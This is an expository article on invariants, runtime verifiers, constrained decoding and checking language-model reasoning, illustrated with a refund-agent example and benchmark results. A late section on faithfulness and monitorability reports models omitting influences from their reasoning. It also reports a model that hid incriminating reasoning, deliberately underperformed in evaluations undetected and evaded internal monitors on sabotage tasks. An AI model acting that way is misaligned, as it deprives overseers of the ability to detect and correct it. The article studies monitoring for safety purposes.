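# Formal verification and control-theoretic invariants for constraining language-model reasoning

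## Invariants and the state of a language model

An invariant is a condition that holds in every state a process reaches. The concept is used in program verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program may do. Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems such as aircraft and robots, has the same concept under another name. Researchers have begun to apply both fields to language models. A model that operates other software while reasoning over hundreds of steps can do harm at any step, so a check on its final answer may come too late. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, covers work that treats the model as a dynamical system and links it to external controllers, which monitor its outputs and send back corrections.

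### Induction over steps

Program verification describes a process by a predicate $I$, which picks out the possible starting states, and a relation $T$, which holds between a state and each state that may come next. A state is reachable if some chain of such steps leads to it from a start. There may be infinitely many reachable states, so nobody can check a condition in each of them by hand, and the usual proof goes by induction instead. A predicate Inv is an *inductive invariant*, as *Interactive Safety Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition* (2024) defines it, if

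$$I(s) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Inv}(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Inv}(s) \wedge T(s,s') \Rightarrow \mathrm{Inv}(s').$$

The left-hand formula is the start condition, and the right-hand one is the step condition. If both are true, Inv holds at the start and every step preserves it, so it holds in every reachable state.

Take a customer-service agent for an online shop, which may refund money only to the card that paid. Write $\mathrm{paid}(o)$ for the card that paid for order $o$, and let $R(s)$ be the list of refunds issued by the time the run is in state $s$, each entry giving an order, a card and an amount. The rule is then

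$$\mathrm{Inv}(s):\quad c = \mathrm{paid}(o)\ \text{ for every } (o,c,a) \in R(s).$$

The state includes the list $R$ because the rule concerns everything the agent has done so far, while a predicate depends only on the present state. Leslie Lamport, the computer scientist who introduced much of this vocabulary in 1977, noted that extra variables can supply the missing history. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that any rule of the form "this never happens" becomes an invariant once the state includes enough of a record.

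Here are two traces, a trace being the recorded sequence of a run's steps:

| Step | Compliant trace | Violating trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request for a £40 refund on order 1182 | Request for a £40 refund on order 1182 |
| 2 | `lookup(1182)` returns card 4417 | `lookup(1182)` returns card 4417 |
| 3 | `refund(1182, 4417, 40)` succeeds | Customer reports card 4417 closed and offers card 9052 |
| 4 | Agent confirms the refund | `refund(1182, 9052, 40)` succeeds |

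Inv holds throughout the compliant trace. In the violating trace, it holds through step 3 and fails from step 4 onward. Step 3 does not break the rule, and the customer may be telling the truth.

A condition can be true in every reachable state and still fail the step condition. Suppose a refund program with no language model copies $\mathrm{paid}(o)$ into an empty variable `dest` and, once `dest` has a value, sends the money there. Inv is true of this program. If `dest` contains 9052 and no refund has gone out, Inv holds, but the next step violates it. Although the program never reaches this state, Inv doesn't exclude it, and the step condition covers every state that satisfies Inv, reachable or not. Strengthening Inv with the condition "`dest` is empty or equals $\mathrm{paid}(o)$" makes the induction succeed. Finding the right addition is often the hard part of a proof, and *Closure Certificates*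 (2023) attributes it to human ingenuity where no automatic search succeeds.

### The same argument in control theory

Control theorists speak of sets where program verifiers speak of predicates. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set as the states where some function $h$ is non-negative, $\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$, and they define a system as safe when $\mathcal{C}$ is *forward invariant*: a trajectory that starts in $\mathcal{C}$ never leaves it. For a process that moves in discrete steps, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$, this amounts to

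$$h(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; h(f(x)) \ge 0.$$

If Inv is the condition $h(x) \ge 0$, then this is the step condition. The start condition requires the process to begin inside the set. The two fields therefore use the same induction and differ mainly in what their states look like.

Continuous time has no next step to check, so the condition applies at the edge of the set instead. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that, for a smooth $h$ whose gradient does not vanish on the edge, $\mathcal{C}$ is forward invariant exactly when $\dot h(x) \ge 0$ wherever $h(x) = 0$, which means that the motion at the edge must not point outward.

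An invariant may need strengthening here too, as the example of a car approaching a wall shows. Let $d$ be the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed. The obvious choice of safe set, $d \ge 0$, is not forward invariant, since a car one metre from the wall at motorway speed is in the set and about to leave it. If the car is braking at a constant rate $b$, the set $h = d - v^2/(2b) \ge 0$ is forward invariant. It requires the distance to the wall to be at least the braking distance. While the car brakes, $\dot d = -v$ and $\dot v = -b$, so $\dot h = -v + v = 0$, and Nagumo's condition holds. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, the edge of this set lies 25 metres from the wall. The term $v^2/(2b)$ strengthens the invariant, as the clause about `dest` did for the refund program.

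In *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025) describe barrier certificates, a control-theoretic proof of safety, as functional inductive invariants. For systems with random noise, their certificates prove only a lower bound on the probability that the system never reaches an unsafe state. This is relevant to language models because they usually generate words by random sampling.

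### Safety and liveness

Not every requirement is an invariant in disguise. Lamport divided requirements into *safety* properties, on which something bad never happens, and *liveness* properties, on which something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the pair a formal footing. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$ (a run that stops repeats its last state for ever) and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences. With $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of $\sigma$, $P$ is a safety property if

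$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

and a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P,$$

where $\alpha$ ranges over finite sequences and $\beta$ over infinite ones.

The refund rule is a safety property. Once £40 has gone to card 9052, no later step can make it true that every refund went to the right card. The shop may recover the money, but the bad refund stays in the trace, and a program reading the trace can identify the step where it happened. "Every refund request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. After fifty steps without an answer, one could still come at the next step, so a monitor can't declare the property violated until the run has ended without an answer. Adding a deadline ("an answer within twenty steps") makes it a safety property, though the number is somewhat arbitrary.

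The shop wants customers to get their money back, and on the right card. This combines a liveness property (customers eventually get their refunds) with a safety property (no refund goes to the wrong card). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Checking only the safety property is not enough, because an agent that refuses every refund satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety also requires a violation to occur at an identifiable point. Drift, the gradual departure from a goal through steps that may each look acceptable, has no such point until somebody sets a threshold.

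### How a language model takes a step

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the process as a dynamical system. The state is the context $s_n = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$, which is all the tokens so far, from the prompt and from the model alike. To take a step, the model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through its layers, where each layer adds an update to every vector and lets tokens draw on earlier ones. From the last token's final vector it computes a score, or *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities, the software draws one token, and that token joins the context:

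$$y_{n+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big(z(s_n)/\tau\big), \qquad s_{n+1} = (s_n, y_{n+1}).$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how often the model samples a token other than the most likely one. The weights, which are set during training, stay fixed throughout. Since the context only grows, the process never returns to an earlier state, and an invariant must be defined for contexts of any length. *Chaos in reason* (2026) instead uses a fixed-length window that drops its oldest entry at each step, so an instruction given at the start of a conversation can be lost from the state.

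In program verification terms, the prompt is the initial state and sampling defines $T$. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling every token is a possible next step. Any rule about the text that some string of tokens could break therefore fails the step condition. Training can make such a string very unlikely, but to make it impossible, something outside the model has to remove steps from $T$.

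An agent adds another kind of step, in which the model writes a tool call (a request in a fixed format to outside software), the software runs, and its result enters the context all at once. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) models this as a hybrid system, which switches between discrete modes and whose state can jump. The shop's payment records also change, and they are part of the state that the refund rule concerns. A context may contain the sentence "your refund is on its way" even when $R$ is empty.

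### Four places to read the state

A monitor is a program that watches a run and reports whether the specification still holds. In practice, it reads only part of the system's state: one or more of the model's written reasoning, its choice of next token, its tool calls, and its hidden states.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. In the violating trace, a line such as "the old card is closed, so I will use 9052" might well appear before the refund call, in time to intervene. An operator with access can read this reasoning, but it may not report what drove the decision. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes written reasoning as a learned representation shaped by training pressures, not a complete account of the computation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined how open-weight reasoning models handled misleading hints. Of the cases where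 the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the visible answer left it out in 55.4%. In 11.8% of cases neither text acknowledged it, so reading the reasoning as well as the answer would not have revealed the influence.

When a language model chooses its next token, the software running it can read the exact probability of every token in the vocabulary and which token was drawn. A model provider's customers may get only part of this information, or only the text. The probabilities don't show what a token will become part of. A "9" may begin the wrong card number or a harmless order number, and it may take several more tokens to tell which.

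The values in a tool call such as `refund(1182, 9052, 40)` are already named. A verifier here is code that takes named values and returns satisfied, violated or unknown for one rule. It can compare 9052 directly with the payment record, and return "unknown" if the record is missing. The call doesn't include the model's reasons or anything the model does through text alone. For example, an agent can talk a customer into reading out a full card number without making a tool call.

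Hidden states are the vectors that the model computes at each layer for each token. A researcher can follow them across layers for a single token, or across tokens at a single layer. A model with 60 layers and vectors of 4,000 entries produces 240,000 numbers per token. Anyone with access to the weights can inspect all of them, but they aren't labelled with what they represent. Apart from rounding, the context and the weights determine the hidden states completely, so they hold no record of the run beyond what is in the text. They are attractive because they may expose intermediate results that the model computed but never wrote down.

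Reasoning text and hidden states thus both need *state extraction*, a step that turns prose or activations into values a verifier can use. This step is usually itself a learned model, which misses some violations and raises some false alarms. The verifier's verdict applies only to the extracted values. This is a strong reason to check the refund rule by reading the tool call, but rules about honesty or intent have no similarly convenient place to check.

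### Proving, monitoring and enforcing

Three different undertakings go by the name of making a model safe with formal methods, and the refund rule separates them neatly.

One approach is to prove, before anybody uses the model, that its weights never produce a refund call with the wrong card in any possible context. Under plain sampling this claim is false, for the reason given above, and the most one could prove is that the probability is small. That proof would still have to cover every context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{4699}$ contexts a thousand tokens long, so the proof would need a compact argument about what the weights compute. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, considers formal verification before deployment impractical for large models, because their internal reasoning is opaque, their output is random and their developers keep updating them.

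Monitoring requires much less. A monitor reads one run as it unfolds and can report, for example, that the refund went to the wrong card at step 4. It needs no theory of the model, but its result applies only to that run. If it reads the call after the payment system has acted, it is too late to stop the refund.

An enforcement layer is the machinery around the model that can change, block or stop its output. In the refund example, it holds the call, compares the card with $\mathrm{paid}(o)$, and passes the call on only if they match. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, draws the same distinction between systems that observe and report and systems that observe and intervene, and notes that the literature commonly calls both "runtime monitoring". Eight of the 38 studies check actions during execution, seven of them with enforcement systems.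 Another fifteen check before execution, mostly on workflows fixed in advance. This is easier than proving anything about the model's weights because each check covers a single finite plan.

The enforcement layer restores the inductive proof that sampling had broken. $R$ starts empty, so the start condition holds. Only a refund call that has passed the comparison can change $R$, so the step condition also holds, whatever tokens the model produces. The proof makes no assumption about the model's training or motives, but it does assume that the payment record is correct, that the comparison runs on every call, and that money can leave the shop only through the refund tool. If the same agent also has a tool that issues store credit to any account, the money can go to a stranger while Inv remains true.

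## Checking the written reasoning while it is produced

The refund rule is easy to check because both card numbers appear in tool calls and their results. Many other rules concern values that the model mentions somewhere in pages of reasoning, among guesses it later drops. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft Research that extracts such values while the model is still writing and checks them with ordinary code. The system corrects a single run as it unfolds, whereas older methods usually wait for a finished answer and start again if it fails, or have the model write several continuations and keep the best.

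### Poll, fork, verify

On puzzles, the system checks the reasoning after every 40 paragraph breaks. On agent tasks, it checks whenever the agent makes a tool call or receives a result.

The software then has to extract the state. For a tool call, a parser can read the tool's name and arguments directly. For prose, interwhen *forks* the model by starting a second copy from the same text with a short prompt added, while the original carries on writing. In the Game of 24, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, the added prompt ends the reasoning and begins a sentence about the expression found so far. The copy finishes that sentence in about 20 tokens, and the software reads the expression from it. For a maze, the copy lists the moves traced so far, which takes around 300 tokens. The prompt never enters the original's context, so it doesn't disturb the original's reasoning.

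The verifiers check the extracted values while the original run keeps writing, so the run doesn't pause if they find nothing wrong. If one finds a violation, interwhen discards the text written since the fork and resumes from there with an explanation of the error. Once it has used up five corrections, it returns "No solution". However, interwhen holds any "write" call, a tool call that changes something outside the model, until the verifiers have finished.

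### Three verdicts

A rule in this system is a function $\pi$ that takes the trace up to step $k$, written $\tau_{\le k}$, and returns true, false or, while a needed value is missing, unknown. A run complies with a policy if

$$\pi_j(\tau_{\le k}) \neq \text{false} \quad\text{for every rule } j \text{ and every step } k.$$

This has the form of an invariant, but a weak one, because "unknown" counts as compliance. That is unavoidable for most of a run, since there is nothing to judge until the agent proposes a refund. After that, the difference between "true" and "unknown" matters a good deal.

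τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, has a retail policy with a similar refund rule. The verifier that Bhat and colleagues describe takes an order number, the payment source and the refund target, and returns true if source and target match. It runs when the agent calls the tool that cancels an order. In the online shop of the earlier example it would run on `refund`. The order number and the target come from the call, and the payment source comes from earlier in the trace. An agent might arrive at `refund(1182, 9052, 40)` in several ways:

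| Earlier in the trace | Payment source | Refund target | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup(1182)` returned card 9052 | 9052 | 9052 | True |
| `lookup(1182)` returned card 4417 | 4417 | 9052 | False |
| The agent never looked up the order | missing | 9052 | Unknown |

If the check returns "false", the refund doesn't go out. The agent receives a message that the cards don't match and can try again with card 4417. In Bhat and colleagues' formal model of this loop, a run continues after "unknown" just as it does after "true", so the money would go to card 9052 even though the cards had not been compared. The inductive proof for the refund rule needs a stricter layer that releases a write call only on "true".

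### Verifiers from a policy document

Most organisations have a policy in ordinary language but no verifiers. interwhen gives the policy to a large language model (Claude Opus 4.7 in the experiments), along with a description of the task and a list of the agent's tools. The model writes a verifier for each rule and a map from tool calls to the verifiers that should run on them. This happens once, before deployment. For the telecom policy of τ²-bench, it took about 35,000 tokens and cost about $2.

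Code from a language model may be wrong, so a second version of the pipeline adds proofs. It uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every proof. For each rule, the language model writes a formal specification, then a verifier, and then a proof that the two agree on every input:

$$\forall x:\quad \mathrm{check}(x) = \mathtt{true} \iff \mathrm{Spec}(x).$$

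`Spec` is a logical statement for people to read, and `check` is the verifier program that runs during deployment. The equivalence means that `check` accepts everything `Spec` allows and nothing it forbids. If Lean rejects the proof of this equivalence, the language model tries again. Because Lean checks the proof, nobody has to read the verifier's code or trust the model that wrote it.

A person still has to compare the specification with the policy. Bhat and colleagues had someone do this for all 20 rules of the telecom policy, and that person found no mismatches. Their refund example shows how a mismatch could arise. In the main text, refunds may go only to the payment source, but in the retail policy listed in the appendix, they may go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A verifier for the narrower rule could have a correct proof and still block legitimate refunds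 to gift cards.

The equivalence doesn't cover the map from tool calls to verifiers either. If the map leaves out a tool that can move money, the verifier won't run when that tool is called, even if the verifier itself is correct. A rule such as "prioritize customer satisfaction" has no obvious specification, so somebody must first decide what it requires.

### Results on agent tasks

The main experiment ran Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters, on 114 telecom tasks from τ²-bench. In *solo mode*, the agent has all the tools and receives the customer's information at the start. A task counts as a success if the simulated environment ends in the right state and the agent took the expected actions.

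| Verifiers, solo mode | Task score | Output tokens relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 32.17% | 100% |
| From the prompt only | 38.67% | 112% |
| From the policy | 42.11% | 117% |
| From the policy, plus rules mined from traces | 71.10% | 97% |
| The same, plus checks drawn from the prompt | 87.70% | 97% |
| The same full set, with policy verifiers proved in Lean | 83.77% | 112% |

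The policy verifiers raised the score by 10 points, the mined rules by another 29 and the prompt checks by 17 more. The policy verifiers added so little because the policy was incomplete. For instance, it capped a data top-up at 2 GB, so an agent could add 1 GB without breaking a written rule, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. To find such gaps, the researchers ran the model on ten training tasks, inspected the traces, amended the policy and generated the verifiers again. They evaluated on separate tasks, but some of the 29 points still come from telling the agent what this benchmark's scoring requires.

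A policy also consists mostly of safety properties, and the prompt checks add the missing liveness part. A small model reads the customer's request and lists the tool calls needed to fulfill it. Interwhen then checks that the agent has made those calls before the conversation ends. On their own, these checks raised the baseline by less than 7 points, so they don't explain the full system's gain.

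The scores measure task success, so 87.70% is not a compliance rate. For two rules whose compliance can be determined from the logs, compliance rose from 62% without verifiers to 100% with them. The Lean verifiers scored about four points below hand-validated Python verifiers. That is a fairly small drop for skipping the validation, though the proofs cover only whether the code matches the specification.

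In *dual mode*, the agent works with a simulated customer who also acts on the shared environment. The score rose from 24.56% to 41.20% with policy verifiers and to 55.26% with the full set. Dual mode is harder in every configuration, plausibly because interwhen can correct the agent but not the customer. The same verifiers also raised other models' scores in solo mode, from 47.1% to 84.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 71.5% to 94.7% for GPT-5.4 Mini. On VitaBench, a harder benchmark of travel bookings, the gains were 6 points for Haiku, 4.3 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 2.7 for the full GPT-5.4. Perhaps stronger models make fewer errors that such verifiers can correct, but three models on one benchmark are too few to establish that.

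On AgentSafetyBench, which tests whether agents avoid unsafe actions, policy verifiers raised the safety score from 48.75% to 58.34%, and adding checks drawn from the prompt raised it to 72.31%. A trained model supplied with the benchmark assigns the score. On tasks that the agent could have completed safely, its helpfulness fell from 98.24% to 95.38% with the policy verifiers and to 89.26% with the full set. Bhat and colleagues attribute this over-blocking to the vague policy, which warned, for example, against calling tools before obtaining "the necessary information". A verifier needs a definite condition, and theirs erred on the side of caution. Helpfulness also fell, as it should, on tasks that could not be completed safely, from 72.32% to 59.20%.

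### Results on reasoning text

In all these agent tasks, the verifiers read tool calls, tool results and a few values from the customer's messages. The results are therefore good evidence for checking a tool interface, but the puzzle results are more informative about checking prose. With Qwen3-30B, interwhen raised accuracy on mazes from 88.5% to 97.7%, on questions about the relative positions of places on a map from 74.7% to 84.7%, and on large logic-grid puzzles from 79.2% to 92.2%.

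Bhat and colleagues also tried the same verifiers on final answers alone, with up to four attempts. On mazes, this reached 88.8%, compared with 97.9% when interwhen also checked the reasoning. On the Game of 24, both methods reached 99.5%. The difference between the tasks makes sense because a maze answer is one letter out of four, which gives a verifier almost nothing to test, while each move in the reasoning can be checked against the walls. An answer in the Game of 24 contains the whole calculation, so checking it at the end catches the same mistakes.

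Most of the benefit on mazes came from the first correction. The researchers replayed saved traces with and without the verifier's message and measured the probability the model gave to the right answer. The first message raised that probability from 0.40 to 0.88 on average. Later messages raised it less because the model was more often right already.

These checks depend on extracting the right values. In about 12,000 states extracted from maze reasoning, 5 were wrong (0.04%) and 15 were missing (about 0.1%). A parser made no errors on 14,587 tool calls, and a small model made none when extracting 398 values from customers' messages. Replacing that small model with GPT-5.4 changed the telecom score by 0.02 points.

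These rates are low, but zero errors in 398 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.75%, using the usual 95% bound. At that rate, a run that needed a hundred such values would more likely than not contain at least one wrong value. The tasks were also favourable because they used values with a simple written form, such as maze coordinates and account numbers. The experiments didn't test judgments like whether a customer has really agreed to a charge, which is much harder to determine from a conversation.

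### Translating every step into logic

interwhen extracts only the values that particular rules need. A more ambitious approach translates each step of the reasoning into a formula and checks that it follows from what came before. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, do this with Z3, a solver that searches for ways to satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. To test whether a claim $F$ follows from premises $P$, Z3 looks for a case in which the premises hold and the claim fails:

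$$P \models F \iff P \wedge \neg F \text{ has no solution.}$$

In their example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The model writes "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". Z3 can't derive this from the birth year alone because it has no built-in definition of age. A language model therefore proposes the missing commonsense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. With this premise added, Z3 confirms the step. The next step applies the source document's rule that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify, so Charlie qualifies.

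A step can fail because it can't be translated, because it contradicts what the system has already accepted, or because it is ungrounded, meaning that no acceptable premise makes it follow. The last two are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues write that if the model had claimed "at most 15", the added premise would contradict it. But the formula they print sets an upper limit of 18, which leaves open that Charlie is 15 or younger, so Z3 could only find the claim unsupported.

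A chain of reasoning passes if every one of its steps does. Feng and colleagues tested chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers among passed chains | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (small sets of logical rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| LegalBench-SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

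These rates are for whole chains, so the rate per step must be higher. If each chain had ten steps that passed independently, a 25% pass rate for chains would correspond to about 87% for steps. Still, most chains outside artificial logic puzzles fail at some step, most often because the step is ungrounded. Passing is associated with an 18-point increase in accuracy on ProofWriter, but only a 3-point increase on BioASQ.

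Without the invented premises, the pass rates fall to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%, because ordinary reasoning leaves most of its assumptions unstated. But a system that may add premises can also add a false one and use it to prove the step. Feng and colleagues had a language model judge the premises, and on the tax-law questions it rejected about one in six of those drawn from common sense.

They also returned the failures to the model and let it revise its reasoning. On ProofWriter, this raised the pass rate from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the model did not get better at the task. The share of correct answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%.

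*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to mathematics, using Lean instead of Z3. For each step, GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem that would justify the step, and an automated prover tries to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, not formalised, proved, or formalised but unproved. The prover succeeded on 81.2% of the 30,809 theorems produced from reasoning about 500 problems in a standard mathematics dataset. This percentage excludes steps that were never formalised, and some geometry and combinatorics is hard to express in Lean.

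A correct step may go unproved because GPT-4o mistranslated it or the prover ran out of its 16 attempts, so Safe doesn't reject steps. It feeds the sequence of states into a small neural network that scores the whole solution, then combines that score with one from a separate learned model. The proofs of individual steps are genuine, but the answer is still selected by a learned score. When Safe picked the best of five solutions by Llama 3.1 on a test of 500 problems, it was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the strongest learned scorer alone and 49.1% for a single solution.

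Safe checks a solution once it is complete. *LogicTrack* (2026) runs the solver during the reasoning, as interwhen does with its verifiers. The model must present each step as a new conclusion with its context and an explanation. A second model formalises the step, and the solver tests it before the reasoning continues. The result is used as a reward to guide a search over possible next steps.

### When the translation repairs the mistake

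A solver can only check the formula it receives. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often translating a claim into a formula changes its meaning. The researchers took reasoning steps that people had marked as valid, altered each one to make it invalid, and had eight systems translate both versions into Lean. If Lean can prove the translation of an invalid step, the translator must have altered its meaning, which the researchers call *silent correction*. The test needs no human-written translations, and it can only underestimate the problem, because a prover sometimes fails to find a proof that exists.

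In one case, a step assumed that $3^x = 5$ and drew a conclusion containing the number 45, which the researchers changed to 51. A translator called Kimina correctly declared $x$ a real number for the original step, but declared it a natural number for the altered version. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and any statement follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean accepted the false conclusion.

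All four specially trained translators showed high rates of silent correction, and those that did best on valid steps did it most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it significantly less. Silent correction is an especially serious failure for catching reasoning errors, because the violation is missed and the step still receives a valid proof. It also undermines the natural remedy of training translators to produce more provable output. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports that training can make a model's solver programs better grounded in the input and less often vacuous, which is closer to what is needed.

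A passed check therefore shows that one formula follows from others. Feng and colleagues state that it can't guarantee that the premises or the original sentences are correct. Perhaps the most dependable benefit of such systems is that a person can read the premises and formulas and judge them.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

The main objection, which applies even if the translation is perfect, is that a model can write a valid argument for an answer it reached in some other way. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found cases where a misleading hint influenced the model, but the model did not acknowledge this influence in either its reasoning or its answer.

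This objection doesn't matter if the aim is only to establish a conclusion, because a correct proof of a theorem or a path through a maze is valid however the model found it. It matters when the text is used as evidence about the model, for example about whether it intends to follow the refund rule or get around it, because a monitor reading the text can't find a reason the model left out.

Evidence from 2025 was fairly encouraging. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored the reasoning of several leading models for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). The scores were high on difficult benchmarks. Coverage differs from faithfulness because a text can contain a sufficient argument that the model didn't use. Emmons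 and colleagues present their measure as a complement to tests against models that are trying to evade a monitor. Before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggle to control their written reasoning, which would make such evasion difficult.

OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The worry looks justified. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes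 got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. But monitorability also fell in the standard evaluations, according to the model's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Forkast, a trade news site, links the less legible reasoning to an architecture called recurrent depth, which OpenAI's overview doesn't mention.

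Some findings in the overview are also reassuring. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, which may limit evasion to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also violated security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. However, a model can become better behaved and harder to monitor at the same time, and better behavior doesn't remove the need for monitoring, because an operator would still want to know about the remaining violations. OpenAI concludes that auditing has to go beyond written reasoning, and its monitors read whole trajectories.

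The usual reply to the objection is that checking actions does not require faithful reasoning, just as the proof for the refund rule did not depend on the agent's motives. This is correct, so interwhen's telecom results would still hold if Qwen3's reasoning turned out to be unfaithful.

The reply depends on where the values come from, and interwhen takes the payment source from the partial trace. Suppose the agent wrongly writes "the customer paid with card 9052" and tries to send the refund to that card. If the extractor picks up this sentence instead of the lookup result, source and target match, the verdict is "true", and the refund goes to the wrong card. The software should take the payment source from the tool's output or from the payment system, so that the check doesn't depend on the agent reporting it honestly.

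Some misconduct also involves no forbidden action. An agent that deliberately does badly in an evaluation may make only permitted tool calls, without breaking any rule a verifier could state about an individual call. Distinguishing it from an agent that tried and failed requires knowing something about its reasons.

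## Blocking tokens that would break a rule

interwhen lets the model make a mistake and then deletes it. *Constrained decoding* acts earlier, by changing the probabilities from which the software draws each token, so that the model can't write certain mistakes at all. In the terms of the inductive proof, it takes the offending steps out of $T$.

### Masking one step

The software starts from a formal description of the valid outputs, such as a regular expression or a grammar, and builds a parser from it. The parser reads the output as it grows and keeps a state that records how far through the format the text has got. For simple formats there is a fixed list of such states, and the parser is a finite automaton. Formats with nested brackets also need a stack, which records the brackets still open. Each step then goes as follows:

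1. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The parser determines which tokens can still lead to a valid output.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. It draws a token, and the parser moves to its next state.

Take a vocabulary of five tokens, and suppose that the only valid outputs are `refund(4417)` and `refund(9052)`. The automaton allows only `refund(` at the start, then either card number, then the closing bracket. Once the call is open, the numbers might look like this:

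| Token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `4417` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.375 |
| `9052` | 0.50 | Yes | 0.625 |
| `)` | 0.05 | No | 0 |
| `refund(` | 0.05 | No | 0 |
| `Sorry` | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The mask guarantees a well-formed call, but it also makes the wrong card more likely, because 9052 gets most of the probability taken from the other three tokens. To enforce the refund rule, the software would have to read the payment record first and leave 9052 out of the grammar, which gives 4417 a probability of 1. The mask also forces the model to open a refund even if the model gives `Sorry` a probability of 0.9 at the first step, so a grammar for an agent should include some way to decline.

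The method needs no retraining. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that it works with any model that generates token by token, as long as the software can access the full distribution at each step. Step 2 is the difficult part because real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, which rarely line up with the symbols of the grammar. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the example of a formula language with the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. After the tokens `b` and `v`, all three are still possible, so the software has to track its position inside a word as well as inside the formula. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reduces the preparation each new grammar requires, which matters if the grammar changes with every order. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding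 via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) finds the allowed tokens in a single pass over the parser's stack and reports throughput close to that of unconstrained generation, so speed is no longer much of an objection to masking, at least for grammars.

### Valid prefixes and dead ends

Let $L$ be the set of valid outputs. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, define its prefix language as the set of texts that some continuation turns into a valid output:

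$$\mathrm{Pre}(L) = \{\,w : wv \in L \text{ for some } v\,\}.$$

The invariant is that the text so far belongs to $\mathrm{Pre}(L)$. It holds for the empty text as long as $L$ is nonempty, and the mask allows only tokens that preserve it. The process also cannot get stuck before the output is complete. A text in $\mathrm{Pre}(L)$ has a valid continuation by definition, the mask allows the first token of that continuation, and softmax gives that token a probability above zero.

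Masking enforces a safety property, so it doesn't guarantee that the model ever finishes. Inside a quoted string, for example, a model can keep writing indefinitely while the text remains a valid prefix. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that masking raised the share of validly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Part of the remaining gap could come from outputs that were cut off by a length limit before they were complete.

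The proof also requires the checker to compute $\mathrm{Pre}(L)$ exactly. Suppose that 4417 is the only permitted card and that the model writes card numbers two digits at a time. A checker that tests only for digits until the number is complete, and then compares it with 4417, would accept `90` as the first pair. At the next step no pair of digits can produce 4417, so the mask removes every token, the remaining probabilities sum to zero, and step 4 divides by zero. At this dead end, the software can stop with an error, go back to an earlier point, or break the rule by switching off the mask. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, exclude this case by assumption before they prove anything about masking.

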